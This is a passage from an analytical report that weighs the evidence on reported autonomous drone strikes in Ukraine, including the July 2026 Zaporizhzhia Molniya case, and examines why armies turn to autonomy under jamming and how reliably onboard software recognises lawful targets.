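A more specific claim, about Ukraine, depends on one man's account. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten drones had attacked Russian troops without supervision near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The test reportedly took place around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones cut their communications link in what he called "Terminator mode", searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without a human decision.

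New Scientist published the story. Two days later, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarised it, reporting that the ten quadcopters had instructions to destroy everything they encountered and had killed two Russian soldiers. It described the operation as a one-off. If the account is accurate, it satisfies all three claims, and the drones would be a clear example of the kind of weapon the ICRC wants to ban, because they would have selected people as targets.

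The same summary says that the manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, but this is just the manufacturer's original claim. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy's motives do not settle whether the account is true. As a developer, he might gain customers from a reputation for advanced software, but he might also embarrass his government, which officially does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement.

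The evidence for the deaths is especially weak. The drones sent no live video, so nobody watched them attack. Particle News, a news aggregator, says that later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. This part of the front, Chasiv Yar, was heavily contested, so artillery or piloted drones could have killed them. Reconnaissance drone video of the attack would be much stronger evidence than bodies found afterwards, but none has become public.

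Later reports leave out some of these doubts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, an article mainly about Zaporizhzhia, states without qualification that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. Readers who see the claim in several places may think several people have verified it.

### The V2U and Ukraine's tests in Crimea

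Hardware found in Russia's V2U, a fixed-wing loitering munition, has caused a lot of confusion. The V2U has been in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics and image recognition.

Accounts differ on what the V2U's computer does. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes the computer enables the drone to fly and select targets autonomously. The agency also thinks the V2U compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain to navigate when satellite signals are jammed. But an analyst quoted by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media said the V2U's machine vision was used for terminal targeting, "essentially functioning as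 a self-guiding warhead".

One computer can perform all of these functions. But only target selection would support the claim that the drone can choose its own targets, and finding the computer does not show that the drone has the necessary software. Ukrainian specialists have found the same model of computer in an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile. UNITED24 Media says the computer in the Shahed is "believed" to enable target recognition.

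The dates suggest that the V2U did not select its own targets at first. Ukrainian air-defence experts said Russia had begun testing self-targeting on the V2U a few months before May 2026, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian translation of the New York Times report on Zaporizhzhia. Some of those tests involved only terminal guidance. If these dates are right, Russia used the V2U in combat for many months before the tests, so those earlier strikes are poor evidence that it selected targets autonomously.

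Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. According to Antena 3, he said the system attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians.

His statement is better evidence of use than most, because he had run the ministry and what he described conflicted with Ukraine's official position. But he made it in an interview, and no flight data or software inspection supports it. He spoke of civilians, which leaves open whether any soldiers died, but *NYT* (2026), an account by the independent Russian news site Meduza, says that no deaths from the attacks have been reported.

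### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew into Zaporizhzhia, about 14 km from the front. It was heading for a filling station but hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries.

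On 24 August, the New York Times published *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), an investigation based on accounts from drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that filling station, but that its software was to choose the exact target there. The most likely target was the station's propane tanks, because the software had been trained to recognise and attack such tanks.

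Published accounts describe the Molniya flying to a known site rather than waiting over an area, which makes it closer to a one-way attack drone with recognition software than to a typical loitering munition. It is relevant here because its software would have taken over a choice that a pilot or planner normally makes.

#### Where the evidence came from

The investigators had several kinds of evidence, and not all of it came from the drone that killed the three civilians.

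| Evidence | Did it come from the fatal drone? | Who reported or checked it | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio signals | Yes, and from about five drones flying with it | The regional governor, the city's air-defence commander and a crew on duty | A programmed flight to fixed coordinates |
| No control antenna | Investigators say so of the drones in this attack; they also found it on other wreckage | Ukrainian investigators | A programmed flight to fixed coordinates |
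| Nvidia computer | Investigators say so, but reporters photographed those in two other drones | Investigators; reporters saw two, and Nvidia identified the model from photographs | Navigation by landmarks |
| Stored images of terrain | From this attack, but accounts leave the exact drone unclear | Ukrainian officials | Navigation by landmarks |
| Code listing types of target | From this attack, but accounts leave the exact drone unclear | Ukrainian officials and specialists | Software that was installed but not active on this flight |

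Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. The two drones that officials showed reporters had failed to explode, so neither can have killed Bubynets and the two men. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita says these two drones came from earlier attacks.

It is less clear which drone the code came from. Kramer writes that the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted, so officials could read it. Tom's Hardware says that readable computers came both from this attack and from intact test drones. About six drones flew in the group, so a computer from this attack could have come from the one that exploded by the apartment building or from one of the others. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that Ukrainian experts had found the computers in the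 wreckage of "other" Russian drones.

This might matter little if Russia had set up all six drones the same way. Drones launched together for a test probably carry similar software, but an army testing a new system may also vary the settings between drones to see which work best.

#### What the evidence supports

The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone by radio. They don't show who chose the target, because a drone on a programmed route would also be silent. The New York Times addressed this possibility by arguing, in Antena 3's translation, that a drone that only followed a programmed route would not need an Nvidia chip.

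However, the computer and the missing antenna could both belong to a drone that navigated by sight to a point a human had chosen. The terrain images on the chip were there to help the drone follow landmarks, which requires image-processing hardware even if planners have fixed the target in advance. Ukrainian intelligence gives the same explanation for part of the V2U's equipment.

The case for autonomous selection depends mainly on the code. Officials say the code showed which types of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. A drone flying to a fixed point would have no obvious use for that information. If the officials read the code correctly, it is strong evidence that the drone could choose its own targets, and Russia likely used that capability, because it launched the drone without any means for a pilot to choose the target.

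But the New York Times and Nvidia confirmed only the hardware. The published accounts attribute the interpretation of the code to Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose side has an interest in drawing attention to Russian abuses and to the Western electronics in Russian weapons. That interest doesn't mean they invented the code, but it is a reason for an independent laboratory to examine it.

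Other observations fit the Ukrainian account. Three days before the strike, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). He had earlier described a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported the same find and concluded more cautiously that navigation and targeting "may" now run without humans. These reports make it less likely that investigators came up with the explanation only after the deaths, though they also come from the Ukrainian side and rely on similar physical clues.

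Even if a drone could not report back, Russia might have other ways to learn the results of a test. According to Antena 3, Russian reconnaissance drones often fly nearby and can record the hits, and officials believe that Russian spies in the city report on the damage.

#### What the software chose, and what people chose

Even on the Ukrainian account, people chose the filling station. The software had to find a suitable object once the drone arrived, which is a narrower choice than a Harpy makes when it searches a wide area for any matching radar. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says instead that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Kramer's description of a "particular gas station" is more precise and comes from the original investigation. Whether so narrow a choice meets the draft UN definition of an autonomous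 weapon is a separate question.

This division of labour affects who is to blame. A filling station is normally a civilian object. Unless this one was serving a military purpose, the people who programmed the flight had already broken the rule of distinction, and better recognition software would only have made an unlawful attack more accurate. Local air-defence officials told the New York Times that Russia had also aimed its test drones at fuel pumps and military recruitment centres, but they did not know why.

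The software probably did not select the three people who died. If it had selected anything by then, the target was most likely a propane tank, and the drone hit the building on the way. A drone sent to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall if it navigated the same way. The deaths are therefore evidence of poor navigation, and they provide little evidence of how well the software recognised targets. A pilot with live video might have noticed the building or the people below it and turned away, but that depends on how much the pilot could see and whether he wanted to spare them.

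The crash also doesn't show that the software had selected a tank. The drone could have hit the wall while it was still navigating, before target recognition began. The report calls the propane tanks only the most likely target because this is inferred from the code and the drone's direction. Investigators would need a flight record from that drone's computer to learn what the software was doing in the last seconds, and the published accounts mention only stored images and code.

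#### How later accounts changed the claim

Kateryna Bondar, a specialist at CSIS, told the New York Times that this "would be" the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had caused civilian deaths. She called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but that claim is about a programme of tests, not this flight. Rzeczpospolita states her condition explicitly, saying it would be the first case if the findings are confirmed. Several other outlets changed her "would be" to "was", which removed the condition.

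Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". This claim is broader than Bondar's and is almost certainly wrong if the phrase has its ordinary meaning. Once a Shahed is launched at preset coordinates, there may also be nobody who can approve or stop the strike, and such drones have killed many Ukrainians. The Molniya would differ from them if its software chose the target.

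Official reactions have not added much evidence. On 9 July *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported what the regional governor called the first confirmed shooting down of an autonomous Molniya. At a press conference about autonomous weapons on 25 August, senior UN and ICRC officials declined to comment on the New York Times report. In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, and noted that Ukraine had apparently carried out field tests too. He was responding to the reports and did not announce his own investigation.

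Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*, a Romanian account of Türk's speech, notes that The Guardian had reported only one death. The lower figure may be an early count, since the two men died later of their injuries. Hindustan Times covered the case again in October but relied on the same forensic evidence.

#### Why such strikes are hard to investigate

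Ukrainian prosecutors usually have more evidence when a piloted drone kills a civilian. In *Law enforcement officials are identifying Russian units and commanders*, deputy prosecutor general Andrii Leshchenko told the news site Censor.NET that his office uses intercepts of radio orders and of the FPV drones themselves to identify the unit responsible. Prosecutors then look for evidence that its commander knew about the attacks. A drone without a radio link sends no video for them to intercept, though they might still find the order to launch it.

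Mako similarly argues that on the battlefield, an attack without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it was lawful, and the army responsible can more easily deny it. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the code only because some drones had failed to explode or had left usable wreckage, and because Russia had not encrypted the computers. If Russia encrypts them in future, investigators may find a camera, a computer and no antenna, and be unable to tell whether a person or the software picked the target.

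## What autonomy gains when radio links are jammed

Ukrainian investigators say the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no control antenna, so Ukrainian jammers had no control signal to block. Jamming defeats many drones in Ukraine, and the published evidence suggests that most of the benefit of autonomy comes from software that steers a munition to a target someone has already chosen. Advocates of autonomy see jamming as a major military reason to let software choose targets, but this helps mainly when no operator can see the target before the link fails.

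### How jamming breaks the link

A piloted drone may depend on three radio signals: video sent to the pilot, commands sent to the drone, and satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. A jammer transmits strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Without satellite navigation, the drone may drift off course, though a pilot who still has video can steer by landmarks. If the video is lost, the pilot cannot see where the drone is going, and if the commands are lost, the drone may keep flying uncontrolled or crash.

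The radio link is usually weakest near the target. As the drone descends, hills, trees and buildings come between it and a pilot who may be 10 km away. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, recalls that pilots sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there. Soldiers also place jammers around the equipment they most want to protect. Russia's portable jammers reach about 200 to 300 m, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025), which she wrote after dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. At that distance the jammer is much closer to the drone than the pilot is, so its noise easily drowns out the pilot's signal.

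When a link fails over the last few hundred metres, the pilot has often already found the target. But CSIS describes a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border, where a drone may lose its signals long before any target comes into view.

### Flying on without the radio

Armies have five main ways to keep a weapon useful under jamming, and these take very different amounts of control away from the operator.

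When radio links are jammed, a drone can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, as Ukrainian intelligence thinks the Russian V2U does. Software steers the drone along the way, but people still choose the destination. Ukraine uses this method for long-range strikes. Its Lyutyi drone has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, and one operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission. At the time of the CSIS study, an operator still flew most of the final approach by hand.

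Better antennas can also protect satellite navigation. Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua used satellite images to measure how often Russian glide bombs, winged bombs that aircraft release at a distance, hit the tree belts where soldiers shelter. Near Selydove in 2025, the bombs hit them 1.3 times as often as chance would predict. On another part of the front in 2026, they did so about 2 to 3.5 times as often, according to UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate*. The journalists mainly credited antennas that resist jamming, though other changes may have contributed because they compared different places as well as different years. Their explanation does not involve software that recognises targets.

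Another way is terminal guidance, which takes over once a pilot has locked the software onto a target. One widely used Ukrainian system can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, according to CSIS. Russia fits a simpler version to the Molniya. It follows a moving shape that stands out from its background but does not classify it, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The operator therefore has to tell a tank from a tractor. The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently had more advanced software.

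If the operator locks on from 1 km away and the drone flies at 100 km/h, it takes 36 seconds to arrive, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. The operator can still make small corrections while the link works, but nobody can call off the dive once it fails.

Outside observers can find it hard to tell whether a pilot or software flew a munition's final approach. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on software that "takes over and does the job" at that stage. But when the Lancet's maker published footage of a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

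Fibre-optic cable leaves the operator fully in control. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies, and radio noise can't interfere with the video and commands that travel along it. According to Jajcay, whose own unit did not use these drones, the cable can snag on obstacles, and 10 km of it roughly doubles the drone's price. Its weight also reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. A drone on a cable can't safely circle, so it is poorly suited to loitering in the air, but it can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle.

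These methods also make jammers less useful to the defender. Captain Ihor Shutyi, who commands a Ukrainian electronic-warfare company, said that jammers were rapidly becoming less relevant at the front, according to Fragments' *"Waiters" Are Everywhere, Trench EW and Mortars Are Dying Out*. If this continues, jamming will become a weaker reason to let machines select targets, at least at short range.

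The last method is to let the munition search for a class of object without any link, so the operator no longer chooses the target. The Russian V2U is the main example. Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems for the mobile phone network, while those intercepted that October and November had no means of communicating with an operator. She concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

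Bondar also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. She takes this as evidence that the drones selected their own targets. But the V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected these seven. Later V2Us without modems are better evidence, because nobody could have given them a new target by radio.

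### Hit rates with and without guidance

The main published hit rates for small drones come from Bondar's interviews in Ukraine and from statistics that Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept while serving with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of munitions needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate.

| Type of mission | Hit rate | Munitions per hit | Basis |
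|---|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions | 10–15% | 6.7–10 | CSIS interviews |
| Highly skilled FPV pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | CSIS interviews |
| FPV drones with terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | CSIS interviews |
| Jajcay's FPV team, flown missions only | 43% | 2.3 | His own statistics |

Hitting a target takes 6.7 munitions on average at a hit rate of 15 per cent, and 1.3 at 75 per cent. Jajcay puts the cost of a sortie at about $500, so a hit costs about $3,300 at the lower rate. CSIS prices one Ukrainian guidance module at $50 to $100. With a $100 module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, each hit would cost $800. At these prices, the module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth.

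The 70 to 80 per cent figure needs caution because it comes from interviews rather than a controlled trial. CSIS says interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on it, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. The standard for a hit is also loose, since operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point. The Australian Army Research Centre warns more generally that people readily treat success with one system in Ukraine as an assumed truth, even when others have had different experiences.

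Jajcay's figures suggest a smaller gain. He counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target and its warhead exploded, and his team's hit rate was still about three times CSIS's usual range. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of the team's sorties, Ukrainian jamming without advance warning on about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones on at least 3 per cent, for a total of about 37 per cent.

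If some aid had saved all 37 drones, and they had then succeeded as often as the other 63, of which 43 hit, the team's hit rate would have risen to 68 per cent. It would have used 1.5 drones per hit instead of 2.3, an improvement far smaller than fivefold. This estimate could be too low, because terminal guidance can also correct a pilot's mistakes. Jajcay's team also turned down missions because of weather, technical faults or interference. If those count as failures, its success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent, and drones that could resist jamming might have flown some of those missions.

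Neither source measures the effect of letting software select targets. The guided drones in the CSIS figures attacked targets that an operator had confirmed, so an army could gain this accuracy without letting software choose. No published trial appears to compare these drones with munitions that search for their own targets under the same jamming.

Both armies have nevertheless invested heavily in simple guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. Bondar estimated that it wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 and only about 400 of the costlier Lancets. All the mass-produced Molniya types had basic terminal guidance by then, according to Bondar.

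### One operator, many munitions

Advocates also hope that autonomy will let one person direct many munitions at once. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a single FPV strike in Ukraine still typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. Each drone in a larger attack still needs its own pilot.

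In a true swarm, drones share information and divide the work among themselves, so a person gives orders to the group instead of to each drone. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a large armed drone, the Grom, that would command up to ten smaller ones. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm software with another manufacturer. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and Bondar found no evidence that Russia had ever used the system in combat.

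Ukraine had also not fielded a true swarm by early 2025, although it had run small experiments. In December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones instead of infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. The attack kept soldiers out of danger but did not show that a few operators could control a large force.

The V2U may have come closest to a working swarm. Bondar reports that groups of six or seven fly in formation, react when one is shot down and regroup. She suspects that they track one another by sight, but says she cannot confirm it. The later V2Us have no radio link, so even if she is right, no operator can direct the group after launch.

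Terminal guidance already eases the shortage of operators, and a person still chooses each target. In the best conditions, Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to strike. At that pace, if the CSIS hit rates are right, a crew needs about 100 minutes per hit without terminal guidance (6.7 attempts) and about 20 minutes with it (1.3 attempts), so the same crew can hit five times as many targets. Training is also shorter. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas Jajcay says the basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots lasts about five weeks.

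Planners who want to attack many fixed targets at the same moment can enter the coordinates beforehand. Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS, and attacks on that scale do not need a pilot for every drone. Munitions that select their own targets would help more against many moving targets, where planners cannot set coordinates in advance and operators cannot watch every munition.

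### Targets that no operator has seen

Terminal guidance helps only if someone has already found the target. Supporters of machine selection can therefore argue that it matters most for targets that move or hide, such as mobile missile launchers and supply trucks far behind the front.

Terminal guidance can follow a moving vehicle after an operator has locked onto it, but a vehicle that moves between the last time a person saw it and the munition's arrival is harder to hit. Suppose a drone flies 80 km at 100 km/h. The flight takes 48 minutes, during which a truck travelling at 50 km/h could go 40 km. Stored images would guide the drone accurately to where the truck was last seen, but someone would then need a working link to find the truck again, or the software would have to search for it.

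An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says Ukraine already uses AI for "target selection and recognition" in long-range strikes on Russian logistics. He infers this from videos released by Ukrainian units. The videos may not show whether the software found a vehicle itself or only followed one that an operator had marked.

A satellite link or a second drone that relays the signal can keep an operator involved at these distances. One Molniya model reportedly has a satellite link, but with this and better optics it costs about $5,000, compared with about $300 for the original. An army that plans to lose thousands of drones may find it much cheaper to let software search. For these missions, letting software select targets may offer a military advantage even if an operator could do the job.

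Better target recognition would do less for attacks on fixed sites deep inside enemy territory, such as refineries, because planners already know where those sites are and recognition software cannot help a drone that the defenders have shot down. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a RUSI estimate that only about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets, even when they saturate or break through the defences.

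Some hidden targets are easier to find because they emit signals. A radar reveals its position when it transmits, so a Harpy can find one that no operator has seen. A truck parked under trees emits no such signal, so a munition with an ordinary camera has to pick it out by sight.

Another expert quoted by UNN proposes a compromise in which an operator guides the drone to the target area and the software searches for a target only if the link then fails. He warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. His approach would reduce the area the software has to search, but the software would still choose what to hit.

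## Can onboard software recognise a lawful target?

Software can often recognise a tank or a truck in an aerial image, but in recent tests it also missed many vehicles and raised many false alarms, especially in places that looked different from its training images. Recognising the object correctly isn't always enough, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on things a camera does not show. How often a munition would attack the wrong object also depends heavily on how many civilian objects are in the area it searches.

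### How a picture becomes a decision

Engineers build recognition software by training a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal values until its answers match a set of examples. The examples are images in which people have drawn a box round each object and labelled it "tank", "truck" or "person". The trained network can then draw boxes on new images and give each box a class and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the object fits that class.

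A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the network gives an object a score of 0.7 for "tank", a munition with a threshold of 0.6 would attack it, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would fly on. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.35 when they had software mark the vehicles in a set of pictures, and then corrected its mistakes by eye. An army whose munitions had no operator to correct mistakes would probably want a much higher threshold, but the munitions would then pass over more real targets.

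Engineers measure these two kinds of mistake separately. Precision is the share of the software's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the software is right nine times out of ten. The network can recognise only the classes in its training data. If those classes do not include combine harvesters, it may give one a high score for "tank".

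A radar-homing munition such as the Harpy has an easier task, because few civilian objects transmit anything like the signal of an air-defence radar. A match is therefore strong evidence that the source is military. The outline of a truck is much weaker evidence, because soldiers and farmers may drive the same model. Bode and Watts point out that newer munitions such as the Lancet can attack many types of object, some of which may not be military by nature. Makers advertise 18 of the 24 models in Bode and Watts's catalogue for use in populated areas, where objects that merely resemble a target are likely to be common.

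### When the software misreads the object

A network learns whatever features separated the classes in its training images, including accidental ones. If most of the tanks in those images stood on mud, it may partly have learned to recognise mud. It will then do worse at recognising tanks on tarmac, even though the tanks look the same to a person. Engineers call this kind of change between training and use a "domain shift".

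A vehicle detector trained on aerial images of one place can perform worse in another. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in weather, the layout of towns and roads, the types of vehicle, and the camera's resolution and angle as possible causes. The team, which included researchers from the US Army's research laboratory, developed a way to adapt a detector to a new place with less detailed labelling. This improved results by 4 to 23 per cent over a detector trained only on images from the original place.

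*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) reports that fog blurs or hides the features the software relies on, and found little research on this problem in drone images. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) identifies cluttered backgrounds and objects that look alike as other difficulties. Darkness is less of a problem for infrared cameras, because they detect heat. But a truck that has just driven 50 km looks different in infrared from one that has been parked overnight, and engineers have far fewer infrared images than visible-light images for training the software.

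Damage and camouflage change a vehicle's outline, and a decoy can reproduce it. In a US Army exercise in late 2020, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in satellite images, the defence news outlet C4ISRNET reported. Soldiers had put it there for the algorithm to find, so the detection was a success, but it also shows that an object can pass as a tank without being one. An attacker who strikes a decoy usually wastes only a munition, but if the decoy is near a house, the strike may kill people for a target with no military value.

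### When the software is right about the object

Software may correctly recognise a soldier who is no longer a lawful target because he is badly wounded or surrendering. The usual training data do not label such soldiers separately. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on a public set of drone images. The set has seven classes, including "soldier", "tank" and "vehicle", but none for a soldier who has surrendered or for a civilian.

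Engineers could train the software to recognise surrender using pictures of people with raised hands or white flags, and a munition could break off its attack whenever it found a match. But aerial images of real surrenders are rare, and people surrender in many ways. The software may also be unable to tell from above whether a man lying still in a ditch is wounded, dead or taking cover, and an operator with the same picture may not know either. But if the communications link works, the operator can wait, look from another angle or ask troops nearby.

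An object's status can also depend on facts the picture does not show. In the ICRC's example, a bus looks the same after it has gone back to carrying civilians. A correct match with a propane tank could not have made the filling station in Zaporizhzhia a military objective. Software may count people near the target who are in the open, but it cannot count those behind a wall, and someone must still judge whether the harm to them all would be excessive.

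As the ICRC argues, these problems are smaller for objects that are military by nature. For tanks, warships and military radars, the main question is whether the software can recognise them.

### What recent tests found

Most published tests report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall across different thresholds. A detection counts only if the software's box overlaps the correct one closely enough. A score of 50 does not mean that half the alarms are false, and tests that require different amounts of overlap are hard to compare. The scores are more useful for showing how one system's performance changes with the conditions.

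*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test. It covered eight families of freely available detectors, using 3,316 frames of military vehicles from 80 videos, some filmed by drones over a military site in France and the rest from the ground in Norway. The videos were unpublished, so no public model could have been trained on them. On the drone images, the best detector scored 18.7 as released, and the best score rose to 27.1 after extra training on civilian drone pictures. Small objects in the drone images were the hardest to detect, and no detector scored more than 10 on them under a stricter overlap rule.

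The scores were low partly because the detectors had no training on military images. Some also lost points because their boxes left out a gun barrel, which would hardly matter in an attack. But the task was easier than choosing a target, because Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, vans and cars into a single class, "vehicle". They wrote that a human operator would have to assess whether a detected vehicle was a threat.

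Training on the right images helps a great deal, as a test with infrared cameras shows. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three sets of aerial infrared images. It scored 63.3 on new images from the same sets. They then tested it on two unfamiliar sets, one with a similar view of the ground and one from drones flying much lower.

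| Extra training for the new place | Score, similar view | Score, very different view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Artificial infrared images, made from colour photographs of the place | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Real infrared images of the place | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Most of the training images were taken from 40 to 120 m above the ground, and the most difficult ones from 5 to 20 m. A diving loitering munition passes between these heights within seconds, so software that recognised a vehicle from higher up may do worse just when a last check would be most useful. The results with artificial images suggest that an army could prepare for a new region with ordinary colour photographs, though this would recover only part of the lost performance. This detector, too, only had to find "vehicles" and did not distinguish military from civilian ones.

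Stein and colleagues tested the finer task of telling military vehicles apart. Their detector scored 86.6 on vehicles in plain view and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves caused the largest drop, to 54.1. Adding artificially camouflaged vehicles to the training images raised the overall score for camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to find, so the detector's main difficulty was identifying the type. When two armies use different tanks, confusing a Russian T-90 with a German Leopard 2 could lead to an attack on friendly troops.

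Shuvo and colleagues report error rates that are easier to interpret. They used 1,700 drone images of soldiers, tanks, radars and other military objects, and edited them to imitate night vision, thermal cameras and light fog. Precision ranged from 62 to 75 per cent and recall from 56 to 67 per cent. In the worst condition, which combined light fog with slight blur, about 38 per cent of alarms were false and the detector missed about 44 per cent of the objects. But recolouring a photograph does not add information about heat, so the "thermal" result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform with real thermal cameras. They also trained the detector separately for each condition, but a munition can't be retrained when it flies into unexpected fog.

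### How far the results apply to combat

Armies may have better software than these researchers, because they own large collections of military images and can train it on data from the front where they will use the weapon. A munition also receives video, so its software can combine many frames, whereas most of these tests used single images. Combining frames helps less with persistent errors, since a tractor that looks like a tank in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

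Other conditions of war would make the results worse. Enemies hide their vehicles deliberately, while researchers often imitate this by editing pictures. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), for example, used photographs of 18 types of vehicle from public sources, with parts of the vehicles artificially covered. Liezenga and colleagues found that larger models generally did better, but a cheap munition can carry only a small computer, which is destroyed along with it.

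*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses American attempts to put recognition software on autonomous drones. In it, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on military AI, says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". Some algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer after training on a large amount of data from the Pacific. She attributed part of the trouble to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to different drones, so better recognition alone would not solve it.

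Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite pictures. By her account, its algorithms were not ready for snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American staff collected more images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles. They could adapt the algorithms to unfamiliar scenes because they received the pictures, but a munition without a radio link sends nothing back, so its makers learn little from its mistakes.

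### Why the surroundings matter so much

Even good software raises many false alarms where civilian objects greatly outnumber military ones. In an invented example, a munition searches an area with 5 military and 200 civilian vehicles. Its software flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. On average it raises 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 true alarms and 0.02 × 200 = 4 false ones, so 46 per cent of its alarms are false. If the munition attacked the first vehicle it flagged, it would hit a civilian one almost half the time.

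A manufacturer could honestly advertise this software as 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 201 of the 205 vehicles correctly. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Invented case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Accuracy over all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.75 | 4 | 46% | 98% |
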